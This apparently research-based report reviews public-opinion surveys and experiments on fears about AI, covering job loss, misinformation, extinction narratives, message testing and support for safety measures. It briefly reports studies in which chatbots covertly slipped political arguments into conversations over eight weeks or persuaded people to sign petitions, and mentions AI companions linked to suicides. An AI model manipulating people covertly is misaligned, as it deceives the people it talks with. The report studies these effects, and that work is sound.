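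The survey's design probably lowered the figure for jobs. The ONS asked everyone, including pensioners, about their own lives. Almost half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over. Respondents had also just read a definition of AI that listed voice assistants, shopping recommendations, chatbots and facial recognition, which may have made them think of everyday harms.

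Australian evidence shows how much a country's ranking depends on the type of question. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), hosted by the philanthropic foundation Minderoo, reports a January 2026 online survey of 2,010 adults. Respondents named the biggest risk of AI in their own words, which the researchers sorted into twelve categories, and also rated seventeen concerns.

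| Harm | Very or moderately concerned | Rank of 17 | Named as the biggest risk | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% | 1= | 15% | 2= |
| Crime | 84% | 1= | 11% | 4 |
| Privacy breaches and surveillance | 82% | 3 | 15% | 2= |
| Lost creativity or critical thinking | 80% | 5 | 8% | 6 |
| Job losses | 77% | 7= | 22% | 1 |
| AI escaping human control | 68% | 16 | 10% | 5 |

Job losses rose from joint seventh to first when people answered in their own words instead of rating a list, and loss of control rose from second-last to fifth. The rated item on control described an AI "becoming conscious", so people who think machines can't be conscious had a reason to rate it low. The open answers also split misuse between categories. Misinformation and crime together come to 26%, ahead of jobs, although some of the misinformation may be accidental.

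Australians, like Britons, put fakery, data and crime near the top when given a list of worries. In their own words, they answer more like the Americans Slingshot Strategies surveyed, for whom job loss was among the most common worries. Comparing one country's list with another country's open answers would therefore show a national difference that came from the question format.

Surveys in the same country can produce quite different results on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The Safe AI Campaign found that 46% of Australians thought they did. *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, puts the figure at 64%. That 18-point gap is as wide as the one between the United States (36%) and Spain (18%) in YouGov's survey. Much of the gap comes from people with no opinion, who made up 21% of the Safe AI Campaign's sample and about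 2% of the Lowy Institute's. Among people who picked a side, 58% in the Safe AI Campaign's survey and 65% in the Lowy Institute's thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

Changes over time are safer to compare, because each pollster repeated its own question. The share who said AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose by 12 points in Australia between 2024 and 2026, according to the Lowy Institute, and by 13 points in Great Britain between August 2024 and June 2026, according to the ONS.

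### Asia, Africa and Latin America

People in many poorer countries are more hopeful about AI than people in richer ones. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's poll of 15 countries, Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would have a positive effect on society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative.

People who are hopeful about AI can still fear particular harms. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Yet *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same study, reports that people across countries held similar views of the risks, which included cyberattacks,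 misinformation, job loss, dependency and the loss of human contact.

People in a country can trust AI less than average without being more concerned about it. According to HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* (2025), only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI, ten points below the figure for all 47 countries, but 78% were concerned about negative outcomes, compared with 79% globally. Countries may differ more in how much good people expect from AI than in which harms they fear.

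The Public First poll offers weak evidence that the ranking differs somewhat between countries. Across all 15 countries, the most common fears included job losses, misuse and loss of human control, and many people described AI taking control. In the United States, misinformation, deepfakes and job loss came top, according to Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). People elsewhere may rank loss of control higher than Americans do, or the two news reports on the poll may have picked out different results. Neither these reports nor the summary of the 47-country study gives separate rankings for Nigeria, India or Brazil. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the same weakness in the field, where most surveys cover rich democracies and many cover only the United States.

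Low concern about AI can coexist with low excitement, as in India. Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. New Space Economy (2026) gives the share who were more concerned as 50% in the United States and Italy, 49% in Australia, 48% in Brazil, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that concern exceeded excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea, so fewer than 19% of Indians can have been mainly excited. More than 60% must have felt both equally or given no answer.

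Indians look more alarmed in other surveys. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* describes research by the consultancy Forrester in Australia, Singapore and India's big cities, in which the Indians were the most aware of AI and the most fearful. Forrester found that 45% of them thought AI was biased, and that those who knew more about AI were more likely to think so. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports a 14-point rise in nervousness about AI in India.

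YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* also provides indirect evidence on dependency. In the survey, 55% of Indians, 51% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 48% of Indonesians said they were likely to engage with AI-generated influencers, compared with 11% in Britain, Denmark and the United States. People willing to engage with an artificial personality may find stories about attachment to one less troubling, or more believable because they can imagine it happening to them, but the survey had no question about this.

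### False differences between countries

Two surveys from 2025, one by Pew and one by Ipsos, rank India and Japan in opposite orders. Futurism and IT-Online report the Pew results, and *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey* (Ipsos, 2026) reports the Ipsos results.

| Survey | How people took part | Answer | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | By phone or face to face, depending on the country | Had heard a lot about AI | 14% | 53% |
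| Ipsos | Online | Knew a lot about AI | 39% | 4% |

The samples probably explain much of the difference in India, where an online survey misses people who are rarely or never online. They can't be the main reason in Japan, where most adults use the internet. The wording of the questions matters more there, because someone who sees AI in the news every day has heard a lot about it but may think it boastful to claim to know a lot.

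The same problem affects the hopeful results from emerging economies. Gillespie and colleagues used research panels that people joined and answered online. Their comparison held after they adjusted for age and education, but adjusting can't add the views of people who have never been online. Brazil comes fourth for optimism in Public First's poll, yet in Pew's survey nearly as many Brazilians as Americans were more concerned than excited.

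People also use rating scales differently. Some prefer the ends, some prefer the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever they read. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) found that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and often the same people were both. Many surely have mixed feelings, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern. If that habit is more common in one country than in another, people there will look both more hopeful and more frightened.

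Suppose people in countries A and B have identical opinions about three failure stories, but people in country B answer 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale.

| Story (invented data) | Country A | Country B | Difference from own country's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scams | 4.5 | 3.7 | +0.4 in both |
| Mass unemployment | 4.2 | 3.4 | +0.1 in both |
| AI escaping control | 3.6 | 2.8 | −0.5 in both |

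Subtracting each country's average (4.1 and 3.3) removes the false impression that country A is more afraid of all three stories, but it would also remove a real difference in general concern. The method is therefore useful for comparing how two countries rank the stories, but not how worried they are. The same is true of MaxDiff.

Translation causes a different kind of error. If translators use a stronger word for "concerned" throughout a questionnaire, they shift every answer without changing the ranking. German *besorgt* and Spanish *preocupado* also mean "worried", whereas an English speaker can be concerned about something without being worried. But a poor translation of one item can move that item up or down the ranking. French *contrôle* can mean checking as well as command, so respondents could take a question about human control of AI to be about inspections. Translating the questionnaire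 back into English won't always catch this, because *contrôle* comes back as "control".

Translation alone is unlikely to explain YouGov's gap between English-speaking countries and continental Europe, although most people in the first group read the original English and everyone in the second read a translation. The gap appears on questions about benefits and drawbacks, which don't depend on one emotional word, and Mandate found a similar gap with its own questionnaire.

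### Why countries differ

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies are more positive because AI offers them more. A free chatbot that answers medical questions is more useful to someone with no doctor nearby. But people in Singapore, Norway and Switzerland, which are rich, were also relatively trusting. Among YouGov's nine countries, Denmark is richer than Britain, yet 42% of Danes expected benefits to outweigh drawbacks, against 28% of Britons. Economic growth is no better an explanation. The American economy has grown faster than most of western Europe's, but Americans have been among the gloomiest about AI.

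Trust in government may help explain the Asian results. In the Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI well, and Stanford HAI describes South-East Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. But Pew also found that people's trust in a regulator such as the European Union or China closely follows their general opinion of it, so Indians may be showing that they approve of their government rather than judging its AI policy. If trust were the main cause, it should reduce fear of government surveillance much more than fear of junk content. Pollsters could check this by asking about both in the same countries.

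People tend to be more positive about AI in countries where more of them use it. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot weekly, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons. In Australia, 80% of people who didn't use AI tools thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 52% of those who did. But YouGov found similar weekly personal use in the United States (37%) and Italy (35%), even though their net scores for AI's effect on society were 26 points apart. English and colleagues suggest that many people don't use AI because they have already rejected it.

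Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Europeans are more positive than Americans about AI at work and generally have stronger labour protections. Workers who are hard to fire, or who would receive generous support after losing a job, might understandably find a collapse story less frightening. This explanation fits the results on future careers but not on current jobs. In each of YouGov's countries, between 16% and 27% of workers were worried about their current job, and the English-speaking countries were spread across the ranking. Employers can usually fire Americans more easily than Britons or Australians, yet Britons and Australians were the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

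News coverage and local events may explain more of the gap within the West. Social Europe argues that AI dominates the media in Britain and the United States, that Europe has not yet had a wave of layoffs blamed on AI, and that few Europeans have had to oppose a data centre. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in the European countries. This would explain why, in YouGov's results, Britons and Spaniards differ less about the future of jobs than about whether AI has already harmed them.

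English-language news can't be the whole explanation, because Nigeria, India and Singapore also have large English-language media and their publics are among the more hopeful about AI. Politics may affect how people interpret the coverage. Up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while progressive voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain were mostly positive or neutral.

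Researchers could test the influence of news by measuring coverage and opinion in many countries at once. CARMA (2026), a company that analyses media coverage, collected 6,006 articles from 45 markets in the first half of 2026 and surveyed 300 or 400 people in each of 19 markets. That is about 133 articles per market, and a sample of 300 has a margin of error of nearly six points. A study of this size could identify the most extreme countries, but not the modest differences between most of the others. To show that news influences opinion, it would also need to follow the same countries over time, because editors may publish alarming stories about AI where readers are already alarmed.

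## What happens when people are told these stories

Experiments can show whether alarming stories about AI change people's minds, because researchers decide who reads what and then compare the groups.

Two disputes among AI campaigners depend on evidence about how people respond to these stories. One is whether the extinction story distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, as its critics argue. Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI also disagree about which story would get people to demand them.

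### Extinction headlines and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants from Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

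Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. This question mixes several judgements, so the researchers later added separate ratings of how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Judgement | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
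| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
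| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four predictions would appear to succeed by chance at the usual 5% threshold (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards.

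The extinction headlines raised the credibility of the extinction story by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven effects on those ratings was negative, a drop in judged impact in May, and it did not recur in June.

The June result is also precise enough to rule out a large distraction effect. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.146, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

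0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

A fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. The May and June effects on judged impact average to a drop of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small distraction effect remains possible on that measure.

In February, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, by about two-thirds as much as they raised the ratings for existential harm. Frightening news about one danger may increase general concern about AI, though the evidence for this was weaker in June.

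Participants still rated present harms higher than existential ones on both capability and likelihood, even if they had just read about extinction. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Some may have imagined a lesser disaster, or rated the impact of extinction lower because they thought it improbable, although they were asked to suppose it had happened.

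In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks. The published ratings measure what people think AI could do, how likely that is and how much it would matter, so they are better evidence of credibility than of worry.

The study in which 97 Americans read the Doomsday packet offers a little more evidence against distraction. Hou and colleagues also asked participants whether AI would replace or outperform doctors, teachers and other experts. The data were about seven times more probable if participants' views on this had not changed than if they had. The packet made participants gloomier about AI's effect on society but apparently did not change their expectations about work, though the study had no control group.

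### News agendas and lawmakers' attention

Talk of extinction could push bias or surveillance off the agenda even if no reader became less concerned about them. A study participant can give every harm a higher rating, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

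To test that claim, researchers would need to count articles, committee hearings and research grants on each subject before and after a prominent warning, such as the CAIS statement of May 2023. Search data are only a rough measure of public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when CAIS published its statement and rose slightly again in August 2025, when searches about AI and suicide jumped. They think the suicide stories caused the later rise, which would mean that attention to suicide increased attention to extinction.

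Single-session experiments may also exaggerate how much a story changes minds in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single conversation in a paid survey, in which a chatbot argued openly about universal basic income, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. When a chatbot slipped arguments on the subject into other conversations over eight weeks, it had little effect. The two treatments differed in openness as well as length, so the comparison doesn't show that repetition is useless.

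### Eighteen messages in order

The Seismic Foundation and the communications agency Blue State ran the best-known test of which AI story would move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote messages of similar length and weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

The test used MaxDiff. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

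| Theme | Result | Groups that responded most strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Second, with the least variation between messages | People aged 65 and over with adult children; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25–34 |
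| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 35–44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | None, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18–24 |

Messages about jobs and children did well however Trippenbach and colleagues framed them, and a message's theme mattered more than its style. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises campaigners to use concrete examples of real-life harm.

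Existential risk did badly in almost every group, but the paper's abstract overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It beat two other themes among the youngest adults and was second-worst in some other groups.

A low MaxDiff score also doesn't mean that a message put people off, because the method only ranks the messages against each other.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single sentence can matter a lot. In the mental health theme, one message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average score. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as most persuasive about as often as least persuasive. A differently written message might also have changed the result for existential risk,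 though probably not enough to put it above jobs.

The focus groups cast some doubt on jobs as the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected a threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore choose a message about jobs because the subject concerns them most, and still not write to anyone about it.

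The researchers who wrote the messages also already had a view about which kind would work. They argue that campaigns for AI rules, including rules against catastrophic risks, should begin with everyday harms. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it does give them a stake in the result.

### Three explanations for extinction's last place

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to three features of human psychology. They say they have no direct evidence that these features affect communication about AI, and the message test measured none of them.

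The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. Terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986, holds that awareness of death would cause constant anxiety if people did not protect themselves by valuing their culture and their place in it. Reminders of death should therefore make people defend their existing beliefs more strongly. In a typical experiment, American students write about their own death or a neutral subject, then rate the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. The theory predicts that students who wrote about death will favour the patriotic writer by a wider margin.

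Published studies long supported this prediction. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a moderate average effect (a correlation of 0.35). But journals prefer positive results, so an average of published studies can be too high. Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, had 21 laboratories repeat an essay experiment from 1994, with 2,220 participants in total. They found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited too few people, and that an effect appeared among the larger ones that had followed expert advice. The basic finding is now too uncertain to rely on heavily when explaining how people respond to AI.

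The ranking doesn't fit this explanation well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did very well, although focus group participants repeatedly connected the subject with the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Even if the theory concerns only a person's own death, it would not explain the result for weapons.

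Trippenbach and colleagues' second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After five years it will have doubled ten times:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

If a quantity doubles every six months, it will grow from 1 to 1,024 in five years. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first six months, and expects it to keep gaining 1 every six months, will predict 11. Experiments since the 1970s have found that even well-educated people underestimate exponential growth in this way. If AI does improve exponentially, this error would make superintelligence seem further away than it is, which fits the objection that AI is "not a threat yet". But some experts who understand exponential growth doubt that AI will keep growing that way. Respondents may also have dismissed the extinction messages without thinking about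 the pace of progress.

The third explanation is that extinction by AI lacks any personal reference point. In memory experiments, people recall a word better if they have considered whether it describes them, and Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. This fits the low ranking of extinction, but it fits some of the group results less well. People aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs, and respondents without children ranked the children theme second. These people were presumably thinking of others, perhaps their grown-up children or grandchildren, so personal reference can explain the ranking only if it includes concern for other people.

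There are simpler explanations. Many people think extinction by AI is unlikely, and few would sign a petition about a danger they don't believe in. Others may believe in it but doubt that a signature would help. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology entrepreneur's post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a story in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless because there is nobody to rescue. Researchers could compare these explanations by asking respondents how likely, near and preventable each harm seemed, and whom they thought of as they read about it.

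### Extinction arguments can persuade

People are unlikely to be persuaded of an unfamiliar argument by a short survey message. The audience at Harvard in March 2026 had about an hour, with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, a 35-minute moderated conversation and 13 minutes of questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

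Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 gave a higher probability afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same. The average rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, though the median moved up a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

This was an unusual audience. When other researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, without the clause about companies, the median answer was 5%. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey, so some of the unconvinced may have left or skipped the second. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two researchers.

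Even with these weaknesses, the results count against the idea that most people automatically dismiss the subject. The average estimate rose by 12 points among those who had known only a little about it. But the survey measured beliefs and priorities, not actions such as signing a petition, donating or joining a group.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Messages that change people's minds may not be the ones that make them act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. In conversations with participants, AI models tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

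The conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. But the versions that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most but was the least effective at getting signatures.

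Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. Stories about AI could work the same way. An extinction argument might convince newcomers, as it seems to have done at Harvard, while a message about jobs or children might get people who are already worried to sign something. The Seismic and Blue State test can't distinguish changing minds from prompting action, because respondents only said which message would move them most.

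### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. Its randomised trial with 3,467 participants tested 11 arguments about harms from AI, including job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction, according to ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* dates the trial to March 2026 and reports some of the scores on an index of willingness to act.

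| Argument | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction also came last in the British trial, which used a different method from the American test. Environmental harm came first in the British trial, but it was not among Seismic and Blue State's six themes, so the American test could not show whether it would beat jobs. The British trial did not include an argument about children and AI companions.

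The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores each argument relative to the best one. If so, the scores show which arguments did better but not how large any argument's effect was. Suppose the environmental argument, which scored 100, raised willingness to act by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If scores are proportional to effects, the extinction argument, which scored 14, would have raised it by 0.04 points, about a quarter of a point less.

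More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. That figure combines readers of all the arguments, so it doesn't show whether the extinction argument produced fewer signatures. If each participant read one argument, each group had about 315 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

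Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may help explain the order, because people can be angry with a company that uses their town's water, while an extinction that hasn't happened has no obvious culprit yet. But the Lab did not assign anger at random, so people already inclined to act may simply have been angrier.

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund appeal for research money, the Lab also budgeted for a workshop to share the results with campaigners.

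According to the LessWrong post, the same pattern appears outside the laboratory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching takes far more effort than signing a petition. The petition also concerned a single local project that residents had a good chance of stopping.

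### What was in the news at the time

Results like these can depend on what people have recently heard. According to the post, anger about child safety rose sharply in the British participants' written answers during the peak week of a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. People had been using Grok to make fake nude images of real people.

The American message test and the British trial were both run before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the warnings from AI executives that September. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that focus groups needed a real example, such as the break-in, to find catastrophic risks plausible, which the firm had not expected. Extinction may have come last in the two earlier tests partly because campaigners did not yet have such an example to give.

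## Whether the story people believe decides which safety measures they support

Campaigners test failure stories because they hope that people who believe them will support new laws. The simplest hypothesis is that people want the remedy that fits the story they believe. Someone who fears voice-cloning scams would want harsher penalties for fraud, and someone who expects mass unemployment would want a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Off switches would appeal mainly to people who find misalignment credible.

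A rival hypothesis is that general concern about AI, or distrust of the companies that build it, makes people support nearly every measure a pollster offers. Someone who dislikes AI would then back fraud penalties, taxes and off switches, whichever story they found most credible.

The best campaign strategy depends on which hypothesis is right. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms can create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks. This works only if worry about jobs or children also leads people to support measures against other dangers. Under the simple hypothesis, a campaign about jobs would win protection for jobs and little else.

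### How much support the measures have

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. Most of the specific measures that pollsters ask about also have majority support.

| Measure | Story it fits best | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows (US) | Misalignment or misuse | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
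| Stronger laws instead of voluntary guidelines (UK) | Any | 85% | 10% | *UK Compass* |
| High government priority for keeping AI under human control (US) | Misalignment | About 80% | – | Labow |
| High government priority for protecting workers (US) | Collapse | About 80% | – | Labow |
| Strict regulation instead of minimal regulation (US) | Any | 59% | 25% | Rutgers |
| Tax on work done by AI (Britain) | Collapse | 47% | 20% | YouGov |

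Human control and protection for workers address different failure stories but have about the same support, and at least six in ten Americans must have given high priority to both. Because many people believe several stories at once, the totals can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. Respondents didn't rate everything a high priority, though. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half gave high priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

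The tax is the least popular measure in the table, and a third of Britons were neither for nor against it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, compared with 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among Reform UK voters. This looks like the usual left-right disagreement over taxing business, so support for a remedy seems to depend on what people think of the remedy as well as the danger.

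Many people who expect AI to destroy jobs don't want to ban it from doing so. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that American voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. People may want drastic remedies only where they think the harm has begun. Voters also said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that such answers depend on whether people imagine a payment of $15,000 or $50,000.

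Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Bryson Gillette's poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause as a separate question, and just under two-thirds supported one until AI is proved safe. Nearly three-quarters in the same poll supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both. These respondents probably wanted caution in general rather than a specific policy.

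The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, found a similar pattern in June 2026 when it asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but a temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. The word "temporary" may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the alternative offered. A campaigner could use the second result to claim that most voters want a ban, although most prefer standards.

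### Backing a measure without believing the story

Engagious' focus groups offer the most direct evidence against the simple hypothesis. In the July round, Engagious found that participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
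- The United States imposes stronger export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens have more say over data centres.

The kill switch, the tests and the incident reports fit stories about loss of control or catastrophic misuse, but people who doubted those stories still wanted these measures.

The focus groups were small, but national polls allow a rough check. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent standards and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. So at least 13% of Americans supported the standards without having that concern, or about half of those who weren't concerned. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans thought government had done too little to regulate AI, while 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively. So at least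 23% wanted more regulation without expecting a bad result overall.

These people may be reasoning quite sensibly. A homeowner who thinks a fire unlikely can still want a smoke alarm. In general, a measure is worth having if

chance of the harm × size of the harm prevented > cost of the measure

Survey respondents give up almost nothing by supporting a kill switch, so even a small chance of disaster is enough to justify one. Belief should matter more for measures that require people to give up something they value, such as a ban on a useful product, because those who think disaster is unlikely have good reason to oppose them.

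The wording of a measure also affected support. Conservatives in the focus groups were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the specific rules, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that government could enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Some participants did want a remedy that matched a particular fear. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China and other countries getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would not restrain China, and this led most of them to support a binding international agreement, even though conservatives are often sceptical of treaties.

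General concern about AI doesn't make people support every restriction. In *UK Compass*, respondents chose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues. On the four with the clearest results, including child safety and independent oversight, they chose the protective option by ratios from three to one to seven to one. But on letting technology companies use patients' NHS data to improve services, the two sides were only seven points apart. People probably weigh a restriction against what they would lose, and better health care is a benefit they can easily imagine.

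### Why a raw correlation misleads

People who fear losing control of AI also tend to worry about scams, job losses and other risks. If a survey finds that they are more likely to support mandatory safety tests, the reason could be their fear of losing control or any of these other worries.

In the Clearer Thinking study, pairs of concerns correlated at 0.48 on average. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) provides a second estimate. It asked Americans about eight worries, which ranged from a robot recommending their cancer treatment to AI-generated calls that trick people out of credit card details. The answers formed a scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people, and for k questions with an average correlation of r it is roughly

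alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With eight questions and an alpha of 0.87, the average correlation is about 0.46, almost the same as in the Clearer Thinking study.

A partial correlation measures the link between two things among people who are alike on a third. If x is fear of losing control, z is fear of scams and y is support for safety tests, the formula is

partial correlation of x and y = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

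Suppose the two fears correlate at 0.48 and each correlates with support at 0.40, which is an invented figure. The partial correlation is then

(0.40 − 0.48 × 0.40) ÷ √((1 − 0.48²) × (1 − 0.40²)) = 0.208 ÷ 0.804 = 0.26

Among people who are equally afraid of scams, the link between fear of losing control and support for tests falls from 0.40 to about 0.26. The link between fear of scams and support for tests also falls to about 0.26 among people who are equally afraid of losing control.

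Adding more worries reduces the figure further. If a survey measured all sixteen Clearer Thinking concerns, with every pair correlated at 0.48 and each concern correlated with support at 0.40, the partial correlation for any one concern would be only about 0.04. Together the sixteen would still explain about 31% of the variation in support, but nearly all of that would come from what the concerns have in common, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

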